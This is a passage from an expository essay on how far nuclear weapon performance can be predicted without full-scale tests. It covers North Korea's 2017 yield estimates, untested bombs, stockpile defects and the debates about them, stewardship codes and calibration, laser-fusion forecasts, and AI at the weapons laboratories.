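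The sixth test, on 3 September 2017, had a magnitude about two units higher than the 2006 test, which with $b = 0.75$ corresponds to a yield several hundred times as large. But estimates of the yield differed by a factor of five. CSIS's *North Korea Conducts 6th Nuclear Test* gives early figures of 50 to 60 kilotons from South Korea's weather agency and more than 100 from a Norwegian group. American intelligence first estimated 140 kilotons, according to The Diplomat's *North Korea's sixth test was a 140 kiloton advanced nuclear device* (2017). The American Geophysical Union's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* reports a later estimate of about 250 kilotons, from a study that allowed for the site's geology.

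Some of the spread came from uncertainty about the magnitude. The US Geological Survey reported 6.3, and a value of 6.1 would almost halve the calculated yield. Depth added more uncertainty, because a deeper explosion needs a larger yield to produce the same magnitude. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) puts the last two explosions 1 to 1.5 kilometres down. By every estimate, the 2017 device was much more powerful than anything North Korea had tested before.

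American intelligence thought the device could have been either a two-stage hydrogen bomb, as North Korea announced, or a boosted fission bomb. Shortly before the test, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting what looked like a two-stage device, and satellite images had shown that the country was producing lithium-6 and tritium. But the device in the photographs may not have been the one that exploded, and boosted fission bombs also need tritium.

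Even a yield of 250 kilotons doesn't prove that the device had two stages, because the single-stage devices tested by the United States in 1952 (King) and the Soviet Union in 1953 both yielded more. A yield of several megatons would have been strong evidence for two stages. A low yield doesn't rule out a thermonuclear device either. Ray Kidder, a former Livermore weapons designer, told the Los Angeles Times that India's small explosion could still have come from one.

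Radioactive debris could provide better evidence. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that particles collected from the air soon after a test can show whether the bomb used plutonium or uranium, and whether fusion contributed substantially. A well-sealed underground test releases few or no particles, and nobody has published debris measurements that settle what North Korea exploded in 2017. The jump in yield and eleven years of testing make a two-stage weapon plausible, but it remains unproven.

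### Who gains from a successful test

Governments test partly to impress other governments, and a bomb that is publicly known to have failed is a poor deterrent. They can overstate a yield at little risk because they control the site, the samples and the design information that critics would need to disprove the claim. The scientists involved also have reputations at stake. In India, the laboratory that designed the thermonuclear device produced most of the evidence that it had worked.

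Critics of the official yields also had interests at stake. Santhanam used the alleged failure to argue that India should not sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, which would have prevented another attempt. He had publicly supported the official account for years after 1998. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reports that some of the American seismologists who disputed India's figures wanted to show that the treaty's monitoring network worked, at a time when doubts about it were making ratification difficult in the US Congress. These interests are a reason to check the measurements, but they do not by themselves make any of the estimates wrong.

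Official claims of success are weak evidence of how often nuclear designs worked the first time. North Korea's 2006 test counts as a failure only because outsiders happened to learn the forecast yield. If India's thermonuclear device had failed just as badly, the 12-kiloton fission bomb that exploded at the same time would have hidden much of the shortfall from distant seismometers.

The uncertainty also affects India's later work. Chidambaram (2008), in *The May 1998 Pokhran tests*, writes that the tests "established the computer simulation capability" to predict the yields of related designs. He and Kakodkar argued in 2009 that India needed no more tests. That argument depends on knowing how the thermonuclear device performed. The Bhabha scientists may have secret measurements that show this, but if they adjusted their codes to reproduce 45 kilotons and the device produced only 25, the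 codes could overestimate the yield of every weapon based on that device.

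## Weapons fielded without a full test and the defects found later

India exploded its hydrogen bomb at least once, but other governments have relied on types of nuclear weapons they had never exploded. The United States dropped such a bomb on Hiroshima, and it worked. South Africa built six and later dismantled them, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. The American stockpile of the early 1960s also contained weapons that designers had barely tested in their final form. When they later tested these weapons, some gave half their expected yield or less.

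### Little Boy

Little Boy, the uranium gun bomb, exploded over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 with a yield of about 15 kilotons. Its designers at Los Alamos trusted it without a full test mainly because it was simple. Guns were a familiar technology, and engineers could fire this one repeatedly with inert material. They had already tested the faster gun for Thin Man. The designers accepted a weapon that would split only a small fraction of its uranium, which left a generous margin for error.

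The bomb's safety was less satisfactory. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the bomb on the flight, loaded the gun's propellant after take-off because a crash on the runway might have caused a nuclear explosion.

A single success says little about a weapon's reliability. If a weapon fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ successes:

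$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For one success, $p$ is 95%, and for ten in a row it is still about 26%. The explosion of Little Boy therefore added little statistical evidence, so confidence in the weapon had to come from physics and from tests of its parts.

### South Africa's six bombs

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six nuclear bombs and had since dismantled them. They were uranium gun bombs. Their designers had the same reasons for confidence as those at Los Alamos, and they also knew that Little Boy had worked.

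South Africa had originally intended to test and drilled shafts in the Kalahari desert, but in 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed the site, and foreign governments pressed South Africa to abandon it. De Klerk said the country had never carried out a nuclear test. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa, and experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear explosion and, if so, whose.

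The bombs' purpose also made a test less necessary. South African leaders planned to reveal them in a crisis so that Western governments would intervene, and did not expect to win a war with them. This plan required other governments to believe in the bombs. *No Serious Problems* (Mello, 1995) quotes a Los Alamos manager who made a similar point by asking whether an aggressor would gamble that Israel's little-tested weapons would fail. An untested bomb can deter an enemy without being reliable, so a government's dependence on one is weak evidence that it would work.

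### Emergency capability bombs

After the Soviet fusion test of August 1953, American officials wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and they did not want to wait for the Operation Castle tests the following spring. In early 1954 the United States built about five each of two hydrogen bombs, the EC-14 and the EC-16, before testing either design. EC stood for "emergency capability", meaning the Air Force could use the bombs in a crisis although their development was unfinished. The success of the Mike test gave officials some confidence in two-stage designs, and they preferred having a hydrogen bomb that might not work to having none.

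Castle's Union test later exploded a device of the EC-14 design. It worked, but the explosion was about twice as large as expected. A crew that dropped an EC-14 before the test would have planned its escape for the smaller explosion. The EC-16 used liquid fuel, like Mike. Graves and Ogle cancelled the test of its prototype after Bravo, so nobody ever tested the design. The United States retired both types before the end of 1954.

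The EC-14 shows that designers could build a working hydrogen bomb without first testing its design. But Koon, which relied on the same general knowledge that two-stage devices worked, fizzled in the same test series.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s American officials worried about how many more countries might build nuclear weapons, so Livermore ran an experiment from May 1964 to April 1967. The laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could achieve using only unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

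David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive, James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the laboratory's report, placed the three men in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

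The experiment ended with a hypothetical test. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

Frank's verdict is good evidence that newcomers could produce a plausible fission design, but not that designers can do without test data. Livermore's experts could judge the design because they had learned from two decades of explosions which designs worked, and a country without that experience would have had no one able to do the same. Reviewing a paper design also cannot reveal manufacturing faults or the effects of aging. The participants considered their fission bomb "credible without a test" but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

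### Defects revealed after the moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, and the moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. American laboratories continued to develop weapons during the pause. According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), which gives Livermore's view, seven new types entered the stockpile during the moratorium. By 1961 the stockpile contained 24 types, four of which had problems that designers could resolve only with more nuclear tests. Ten more types had entered by 1964, and half of these developed such problems.

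The W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, failed because of an untested change. In 1959 two accidents with the type of conventional explosive it used killed six people at Los Alamos, and the laboratory switched to a safer one. During the testing moratorium, designers could check the new version only with calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They trusted these so much that they did not test the warhead immediately when testing resumed, and it entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they later exploded one, it yielded only a fraction of what they expected, too little for the Army's purposes.

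Another fault affected seven types at once. Some of the material in a warhead is radioactive and decays at a known rate, so designers could calculate how much it would change over the years, but they badly misjudged how much the change would affect the explosion. An aged W45, the warhead of the Navy's Terrier missile, and an aged B43 bomb each gave half the expected yield. The B43 result was especially alarming because it applied to every similar weapon in the stockpile. The decay rates were right, so the error was probably in the designers' model of the explosion.

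Several weapons also turned out not to be reliably one-point safe, meaning that, like Pascal-A, they might have released significant nuclear energy in an accident. Soon after the moratorium began, designers re-examined their old data on the B28 bomb and realised that their safety tests had not covered the worst case. The Air Force suspended missions with the bomb in Europe at a time of high international tension. Designers could switch production to a safer design because they had already tested one.

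The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, had a mechanical safety device because Livermore had run out of time to make the warhead inherently one-point safe before the moratorium. Corrosion later jammed the device, and a large share of the warheads inspectors sampled would not arm fully, so many Polaris warheads would have been duds. Inspectors could detect this fault without a nuclear explosion, although Livermore used a nuclear test to certify the replacement.

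### Later defects

The problems continued after the laboratories had gained much more experience. In about 1980, when the W80 warhead for air-launched cruise missiles was almost ready for deployment, Los Alamos tested it at the lowest temperature it was supposed to withstand. Designers had already carried out successful nuclear tests, extensive computer calculations and non-nuclear tests at the same low temperature, and had found no sign of trouble. But in this test the primary produced too little of its expected yield to have set off the secondary. In 1987 designers still could not reproduce the failure in a calculation from basic physics.

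Livermore had two milder surprises. The W84, a warhead for ground-launched cruise missiles, yielded less than expected when designers tested one that had been in service for a year. It differed only slightly from the versions they had tested during development, and none of the known changes explained the shortfall. The conventional explosive in the W68, the warhead of the Poseidon submarine missile, was slowly decomposing, so Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive that it had tested years earlier. The rebuilt warhead's yield was also lower than expected, though still acceptable, and Miller and colleagues could not explain this shortfall either.

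The next table summarises the 15 types that Miller and colleagues list. The letter W stands for a warhead and B for a bomb.

| Weapon | Use | Published problem |
|---|---|---|
| W52 | Sergeant missile | Fraction of expected yield after a change of explosive |
| W45 | Terrier missile and others | Half the expected yield when aged; explosive lost its shape |
| B43 | Bomb | Half the expected yield when aged; not one-point safe in all conditions |
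| W44, W50, B57, W59 | Anti-submarine rocket, Pershing I missile, bomb, Minuteman I missile | Same two concerns as the B43 |
| B28/W49 | Bomb and early ballistic missiles | Same ageing concern as the B43 |
| W47 | Polaris missile | Corroding fissile material; vulnerable to missile defences; safety device jammed |
| W68 | Poseidon missile | Decomposing explosive; rebuilt version fell short |
| B61 | Bomb | Explosive replaced for safety; sensitive to cold |
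| W79 | Artillery shell | One part too hard to make in time |
| W80 | Air-launched cruise missile | Small fraction of expected yield when cold |
| W84 | Ground-launched cruise missile | Lower yield than expected |
| Unnamed | Secret | Concern about one-point safety |

These 15 types make up more than a third of the 41 the two laboratories had put into the stockpile since 1958, but not all of them were duds. The Army knowingly accepted the W79 with a reduced capability, and the original B61 was reliable but fell short of later safety standards. A weapon that is not one-point safe may still explode as intended when used. Nearly half of the 15 types shared the same ageing problem, so the cases are also not independent.

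How much a low yield matters depends partly on the weapon's purpose. The area exposed to a given level of blast grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a bomb with half its intended yield still devastates about 63% of the intended area. That shortfall is a serious defect in a weapon meant to destroy a buried missile silo, but it hardly matters against a city. A low yield in the primary is more serious, because even a modest shortfall may prevent the secondary from igniting and so remove most of the weapon's yield.

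### The argument between Rosengren and Kidder

In 1983 Jack Rosengren, a former weapons designer, published several of these cases in the report *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*. He argued from experience that a ban on underground tests would severely weaken the United States' ability to keep its weapons reliable. Opponents of a test ban often cited the report.

Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, disagreed. His *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report* (1986) concluded that none of Rosengren's examples showed that nuclear tests were necessary to maintain confidence in thoroughly tested weapons. Rosengren replied the same year. In a second response, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* (1987), Kidder wrote that the W56, W58 and W68 had needed no nuclear tests to find or correct their problems, while the W45, W47 and W52 had entered the stockpile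 without adequate testing.

Members of Congress then asked Livermore to let Kidder study the question with access to secret records. The laboratory agreed, but its managers, Miller and colleagues, also wrote their own report. Both reports came out in October 1987 and reached opposite conclusions from almost the same cases. Kidder's report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), reviewed 14 problem designs and concluded that they had little if any relevance to the stockpile of 1987.

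Kidder attributed nine of the 14 to the rush to build weapons during the moratorium. The W52 supports this explanation best, because its designers changed the explosive without a nuclear test. The W45 and the B43 support it too, because nobody had tested aged versions before deployment. The W58, a later Polaris warhead, supports Kidder in a different way. Designers dealt with its corroded parts without a new nuclear test, although they relied on what an earlier test had shown about similar corrosion in another weapon.

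Mello, who wrote for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs and drew heavily on Kidder, attributes the other five cases to inadequate testing as well. In two, the production weapon differed from the tested prototype. In two more, nobody had tested the weapon under the stresses it would meet on the way to its target. The fifth case was the W68.

The defects in the W80 and W84 are Rosengren's best evidence, although they were found too late to be explained by the moratorium. Experienced designers had thought both weapons were adequately tested. Kidder could reply that they had not tested the W80 in the cold or the W84 in its production form, but those gaps are much easier to see in hindsight. Miller and colleagues objected that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because designers usually explode fewer than ten examples of a type and cannot try every combination of age, temperature and handling.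 Statistics support this objection, since even ten successful tests leave room for a substantial failure rate.

The W68 supports both sides in part. As Kidder emphasised, inspectors discovered the decomposing explosive during routine checks. But the nuclear test of the rebuilt version revealed a loss of yield that nobody had predicted, and this affected the laboratory's advice to the Navy on maintenance. Kidder was right on the narrower question of whether the rebuilt warhead would still do its job.

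Kidder also compared predicted and measured yields in several groups of tests and found the agreement remarkably good. Between 1977 and 1986, new primaries of the kinds then in the stockpile performed satisfactorily the first time designers tested them. The only new primary that failed had a more complex design than the others, and it failed again after designers changed it. He reasoned that a real device always differs slightly from the one in the calculation, so predictions could not have been this accurate if small differences usually mattered.

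Miller and colleagues did not dispute the high success rate, but answered that designers put extra margin into the first test of a new device. Failures, they argued, tend to come later, when designers trim that margin to save weight, add safety features or test the device in extreme conditions. The two arguments are compatible. Together they suggest that experienced designers could usually predict how a familiar device with ample margin would perform, but could not reliably predict how the optimised weapon they made from it would perform.

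The Defense Department's priorities encouraged such optimisation. Its list of requirements for a new warhead ranked nuclear safety first, size and weight second, and operational reliability fourth. Livermore acknowledged that it could have made sturdier weapons if endurance had ranked higher, but that the warheads would have been larger and the missiles more expensive.

Most stockpile problems were minor or did not require a nuclear test. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) reports that from 1970 to 1985 officials justified only eight nuclear tests by the need to correct defects in deployed weapons, and estimates that a similar number were used to judge how serious a defect was. Together, these amount to about one of the roughly 20 American tests each year. A later study by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons,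 covered about 300 problems over 30 years. According to Mello, fewer than 10% of them would have reduced a weapon's chance of reaching its certified yield by a tenth or more.

Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since Livermore's managers were defending a large part of their laboratory's work and Mello's group wanted that work to shrink. Kidder is harder to dismiss as partisan because he was arguing against his own employer. Bethe, Bradbury, Garwin and Sakharov had all said that the United States could reliably rebuild its existing weapons without nuclear tests. The country stopped testing in 1992 and has since had to certify its weapons by other means.

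The two sides disagreed about whether tested weapons would remain reliable, but they agreed more closely about untested ones. Kidder's defense of the 1987 stockpile depended on arguing that the weapons of the early 1960s had failed because designers had tested them too little. His argument therefore supports rebuilding a proven design exactly, but gives little reason to trust a new or altered hydrogen bomb that nobody has exploded.

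### Failures that never come to light

The list of known failures is biased because it leaves out defects in weapons that were never exploded. If the moratorium had continued through the 1960s, the Army would have kept the W52 and probably believed that it worked. Historians might now cite it as proof that designers could safely change a warhead using calculations alone. South Africa's six bombs and the EC-16 have no known failures because nobody exploded them.

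The known tests are also biased in the other direction, because designers chose many of them to check a suspected problem or to try the worst conditions. Weapons that failed these tests would often have worked in ordinary use, so the failure rate in such tests is higher than the share of duds in the stockpile.

Designers also chose deliberately which weapons to leave untested. Los Alamos skipped a test only for the gun bomb, which it trusted far more than implosion, and South Africa chose a gun design too. Little Boy's success is therefore evidence about simple fission bombs with wide margins. Among more ambitious weapons that entered service before a nuclear test of their final design, the EC-14 worked but yielded about twice its forecast, and the W52 failed.

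## Predicting performance by computer since full-scale testing stopped

The United States conducted its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. It has since kept thousands of nuclear weapons and rebuilt many of them without exploding any. Its laboratories assess each year whether the weapons would work, using the results of old tests, experiments that produce no nuclear yield, and weapons codes. Every assessment has concluded that the country doesn't need to resume testing. But most of the weapons are designs that the laboratories had already tested. In laser fusion, where experimenters could check predictions about something new, the best codes overestimated performance for years.

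### How stockpile stewardship works

In July 1993 President Clinton extended a nine-month moratorium on testing and asked the Department of Energy to find other ways to stay confident in the weapons. Victor Reis, who ran the department's weapons work, designed a new programme with managers from the three weapons laboratories (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, 2016). They expected it to cost 4 to 5 billion dollars a year, about as much as testing had. Scientists would divide a nuclear explosion into steps, measure and simulate each step, and combine the simulations into a calculation of the whole weapon. They would then compare the results with records of past tests (*Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success*, Physics Today, 2015).

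Many weapons designers doubted that this could work. Betz, in *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*, quotes Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, as calling them "extremely skeptical". In 1999 three former senior officials, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, told the Senate that the programme was too immature to show whether it could replace testing. By 2012 expert opinion was more favourable. A National Academy of Sciences study that year found that the country could maintain its stockpile without nuclear tests if it sustained enough funding and commitment (cited in Department of Energy, 2015).

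| Evidence | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Records of old tests | Yields and other overall results from complete devices | Most details of what happened inside, and the effects of decades of ageing |
| X-ray facility at Los Alamos (DARHT) | Images of full-scale implosions with a substitute for plutonium | Real plutonium and any chain reaction |
| Subcritical experiments in Nevada | The behaviour of real plutonium under explosive compression | A self-sustaining chain reaction |
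| Large lasers and Sandia's Z machine | Properties of matter at extreme temperatures and pressures, and small amounts of fusion | The size and full sequence of a weapon's explosion |
| Inspections of stored weapons | Signs of ageing and faults | The effect of a fault on the yield |
| Weapons codes | A calculation of the whole explosion | Anything the models omit or misdescribe |

Old tests provide the only measurements of complete nuclear explosions, but those measurements are limited. Miller (2025) explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that little information about the inside of a nuclear device reaches instruments outside it. Designers could infer the yield and a few other overall quantities, but they usually had to use calculations to explain why a device had performed as it did.

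In 1993 the planners estimated that within ten years the simulation codes would need computers 10,000 times as fast as the fastest then in existence. Earlier codes had treated weapons as symmetrical to reduce the calculation to one or two dimensions. Miller (2010) told the Senate in *The Stockpile Stewardship Program* that Livermore completed its first three-dimensional simulation of a whole nuclear explosion in 2002 and that its new computer reached the planners' target speed in 2005.

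Even today's computers can't calculate everything from basic physics. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), simulating every relevant scale of length and time is out of reach. The difficulties begin with the conventional explosive. The simplest theory of detonation often predicts the speed of a detonation in gas to within 1 or 2%, but its predictions of pressure can be off by 10 to 15%. Solid explosives are harder to model, and experimenters can't easily see inside them.

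For the annual assessment, experts at the laboratories review each type of weapon, and Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work. The directors of the three laboratories and the commander of the country's nuclear forces each judge whether a nuclear test is needed. The secretaries of defense and energy then certify the stockpile in a letter.

Reviewers compare a weapon's margin, $M$, with the uncertainty in the calculation, $U$. The margin is the difference between the predicted performance and the minimum that the weapon needs. In an invented example, a code predicts that a primary will release 10 units of energy, give or take 1.5, and the secondary needs 7. Then

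$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{10 - 7}{1.5} = 2,$$

which looks comfortable. But if the code leaves out an effect that costs 4 units, the secondary fails anyway. A larger margin would have given some protection against this unknown unknown, whereas a more precise calculation of the known effects would not.

According to *Supercomputers offer tools for nuclear testing* (2011), a Livermore simulation showed that the B83 bomb could "fail catastrophically" at one point between storage and target, and the military changed how it handled the bomb. Bruce Goodwin, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, said underground tests could not have revealed the fault because it depended on how the bomb moved in flight.

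Many experts expected the helium produced by decaying plutonium to collect in voids and make the metal swell. In laboratory measurements, researchers found small bubbles but no such swelling, and in 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least 85 years. Hecker disagreed with this estimate. Reis and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives drive it inwards.

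A favourable assessment is a prediction that nobody has checked with a full-scale explosion. Three decades of such assessments show that experts have remained confident and that no inspection or laboratory experiment has given them a decisive reason to lose that confidence, but they do not show how often the predictions are right.

### Calibration and the energy balance problem

During the testing era, computers were too slow to simulate every process that mattered, and physicists did not fully understand some of those processes. Designers therefore calibrated their codes by changing adjustable factors until the calculation matched a test. They then used the adjusted code to predict how the next device would perform.

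A calibrated code can match a test result even when its physics is wrong or incomplete. If a code predicts 80 kilotons and the test yields 100, multiplying the calculated yield by 1.25 makes the two agree. That factor will also work for the next design if the code underestimates every device by a fifth, but it may fail badly if the code leaves out a process that matters more in some devices than in others. Miller writes that designers often needed different calibrations for different tests within one family of weapons, which suggests that many of their factors compensated for missing or inaccurate physics.

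The best-known example is the energy balance problem. In the 1960s Livermore developed its first two-dimensional codes for calculating how radiation and matter move during an explosion. When designers applied these codes to past tests, the explosions appeared to violate conservation of energy. For decades nobody could find the mistake, so designers used a calibration factor, which they had to adjust for the details of each weapon.

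Omar Hurricane, a Livermore physicist, led the work that explained the mismatch. It combined precise non-nuclear experiments, new simulations and a re-examination of old test data. A model based on physics could then replace the adjustable factor, and later experiments with Livermore's largest laser supported the model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also credits its staff with the first quantitative three-dimensional model of energy balance in an exploding weapon. Hurricane received a government prize for his work. The government has kept the missing physics secret, and the prize citation, DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009*, refers only to a "longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly". In 2010, Miller still listed energy balance among the subjects with major gaps in knowledge, so the solution may have been incomplete at first.

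Hundreds of nuclear tests had shown that the codes were wrong about energy balance, but not why. Designers had less need to find the cause while they could adjust a factor and test again. Forecasters had likewise corrected their predictions after Castle Bravo without knowing why they had been wrong. Physicists explained the energy balance problem only after testing had stopped, partly by studying data that the laboratories already had. They also needed better computers and new experiments, so it would be unfair to conclude that earlier designers had simply reasoned badly.

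Experts disagree about how much the codes still depend on calibration. Miller writes that computing power has grown ten-million-fold in thirty years, and that one code can now match tests of a broad category of warheads, often without significant changes in calibration, but that no single approach can yet reproduce the whole archive of tests. Two years earlier, the National Academies found that the tools used to design the current stockpile still relied heavily on calibration, and warned that the methods might be invalid after a change in a weapon's design, manufacture or even age.

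Matching old tests is also easier than predicting new ones, because the people who improve the codes already know the results. Physicists at wartime Los Alamos had the same advantage when they revised their calculation of plutonium-240. A physical model that fits many different tests without adjustment is more convincing than one that fits a single test, but this fit is still weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

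### The fusion forecasts at Livermore

Researchers at the National Ignition Facility at Livermore have made computer forecasts and been able to check them by experiment. The facility's 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, filling it with X-rays that make a capsule of deuterium and tritium implode. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough, fusion heats it further and the reaction spreads, which physicists call ignition. The researchers' goal was to get more energy out of the fuel than the laser had delivered.

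When the facility was being planned, the best codes suggested that it could achieve ignition. The campaign to do so ended in 2012 without success. That year Livermore's director asked Hurricane to lead a team to investigate what was preventing ignition, as Nuclear News' *Omar Hurricane* (2022) recounts. Results improved slowly, and in January 2018 the record was 55 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than 3% of the laser energy in the shot that eventually succeeded.

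Much of the trouble came from small imperfections that the codes had modelled too crudely. Uneven laser light and flaws in the capsule distorted the implosion much more than physicists had expected. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, disturbed the result. The fine tube used to fill the capsule with fuel sent a jet of material into the capsule's centre, cooling it. The designers knew about these parts but had underestimated their effects, which full three-dimensional simulations later helped to explain.

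These errors had also concealed one another. Changing the timing of the laser pulse raised the yield about tenfold, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but other problems then became visible. A better calculation might have revealed several of these problems in advance, but physicists found them by alternating between calculations and experiments.

On 8 August 2021 a shot at the National Ignition Facility released 1.37 megajoules, about 25 times the record of January 2018. *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate* (Cartlidge, 2022) reports that attempts to repeat it fell short. Near the threshold for ignition, small differences between capsules or laser pulses can greatly change the result. On 5 December 2022 the fuel released more energy than the laser delivered, 3.15 megajoules compared with 2.05. *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought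 Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022) notes that physicists had first proposed laser fusion six decades earlier.

This time Livermore's forecasters had put the probability of ignition at more than 70%. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025), a Livermore study in Science, describes the forecast, which combined simulations, machine learning and the results of earlier shots. In outline, forecasters using such a method run many simulations with different assumptions and train a neural network to reproduce their results quickly. They give more weight to the assumptions that best explain earlier shots, then calculate a range of results for the new one.

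A more cautious account of the forecast, in the abstract for Imperial College London's talk *Predicting fusion ignition*, puts the chance at around 50% a week before the shot, still much higher than for any previous design. The two figures may come from different versions of the analysis or different definitions of success. A third summary, the IAEA's *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023), gives no figure but likewise says that the result "did not come as a big surprise".

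One correct forecast is weak evidence of how good a method is. If one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, another gives it 50%, and the event happens, the result favours the first by only 1.4 to 1. The Livermore forecast is impressive mainly because the same approach had given earlier designs much lower odds, and those designs had not ignited.

Unlike the original planners, the forecasters also had a decade of results to work from, including a recent shot close to the threshold, and the new design modified the one used in that shot. Andrea Kritcher, a lead designer at the facility, said in 2021 that designers could set their models to match past shots but often needed new experiments once they changed the design. The codes became useful for predicting ignition after experiments had brought designers close to it.

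The early failures at Livermore show that skilled people with excellent codes can be wrong for years about a device that must operate near a threshold and has never worked before. They don't show that a conservative new warhead would probably fail. Igniting these capsules with a laser leaves very little room for error, whereas weapon designers can often add margin, and the laboratories have a large archive of data from successful nuclear explosions.

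### Certifying a new design without a test

The United States has considered building a new warhead without testing it. In 2005 Congress asked the government to study whether stewardship could support what became known as the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore each produced a design. The designers wanted larger margins than Cold War warheads had, so that small errors would matter less.

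Livermore's design won in 2007. That year JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed the plan for certifying the warhead and concluded that its success was not yet assured. They wanted more experiments and analysis to understand how the warhead might fail and how new manufacturing methods might affect it. Congress did not authorise further development, so nobody learned whether the laboratories could have satisfied the reviewers. Reis and colleagues write that much of the analysis proved useful for refurbishing existing warheads.

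In September 2025, Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, revived the wider argument about testing by calling for new nuclear tests. He compared stewardship to putting aircraft into service without flying them first. He also argued that the laboratories had developed a vested interest in defending the programme and that annual certification had become partly political.

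George Miller, a former director of Livermore, answered two months later. He had co-written the laboratory's 1987 report defending nuclear tests, but now argued that the country did not need them. Miller pointed out that tests alone had never been enough to certify weapons, because designers had exploded too few of each type and rarely under realistic conditions, so certification had always depended on expert judgement too. He said simulations had since explained many of the old anomalies, but did not say which. He also thought that tests with very small nuclear yields would cost too much for the data they provided.

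Schneider is right that no current warhead has had a full-scale test at its present age, and that the people who judge the programme also depend on it. But Miller's argument is stronger for existing designs, because a few more tests would add little evidence about their reliability. In 1987 he used the same shortage of tests to argue that designers needed to keep testing.

His defence is more limited for new weapons. He writes that the laboratories are only now starting to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones but remain within a well-tested "design space". Their size, weight and yield would be similar to those of earlier weapons. He says the questions these designs raise fall between those about an ageing weapon and those about a completely new concept.

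The government is already paying for work on new warheads. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists requests for about $189 million for Livermore's work on the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles, up from $151 million the year before, and about $3 million for its small share of work on the W93, a submarine warhead. The dispute has therefore moved from whether the laboratories should build anything new to how much they can change without a test, and as of 2026 they have not checked their answer with a nuclear explosion.

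### AI at the weapons laboratories

The laboratories are also using AI more widely. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). By October 2026 it included 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

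Many of these projects have nothing to do with weapons. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes 13 that the two laboratories will lead, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. But seven of the mission's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (Scientific American, 2026). Some are about detecting nuclear attacks or tracing radioactive material. Others are meant to help designers and factories work together, run experiments at the Los Alamos X-ray facility, and search the department's archives.

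Those archives hold results from classified experiments and weapons tests, along with unclassified research that sometimes survives only in handwritten notes, paper files or photographs. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, has "no doubt" that they contain interesting things nobody has found. Old test data helped solve the energy balance problem, which gives his view some support. AI could search far more of the archives than a small group of physicists can, and might find patterns that appear only across many tests.

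A neural network trained to predict weapon performance would still have few complete explosions to learn from. Researchers can run more simulations, but a network trained on them reproduces whatever errors the code contains. Forecasters at Livermore used real laser shots to correct for such errors. Old nuclear tests can help correct predictions for similar weapons, but no new full-scale tests are available for an unfamiliar design.

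In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme, announced an experimental flight vehicle called Aires Tide. Engineers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to take it from design to flight tests much faster than usual and at lower cost, according to NNSA (2026). Because they could fly the vehicle to find out whether the design worked, the project is a poor guide to how well AI could design a nuclear explosive without a test.

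Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, warns that faster research could produce dangerous knowledge, and wants Genesis to pay for countermeasures and cybersecurity. Lin regards AI as another step in a long history of computing, but worries that people will treat it as an oracle, especially when judging whether an attack is under way. Zhang reports that Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has rejected claims that his office is diverting money from other research to pay for it.

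### Interpolation and extrapolation

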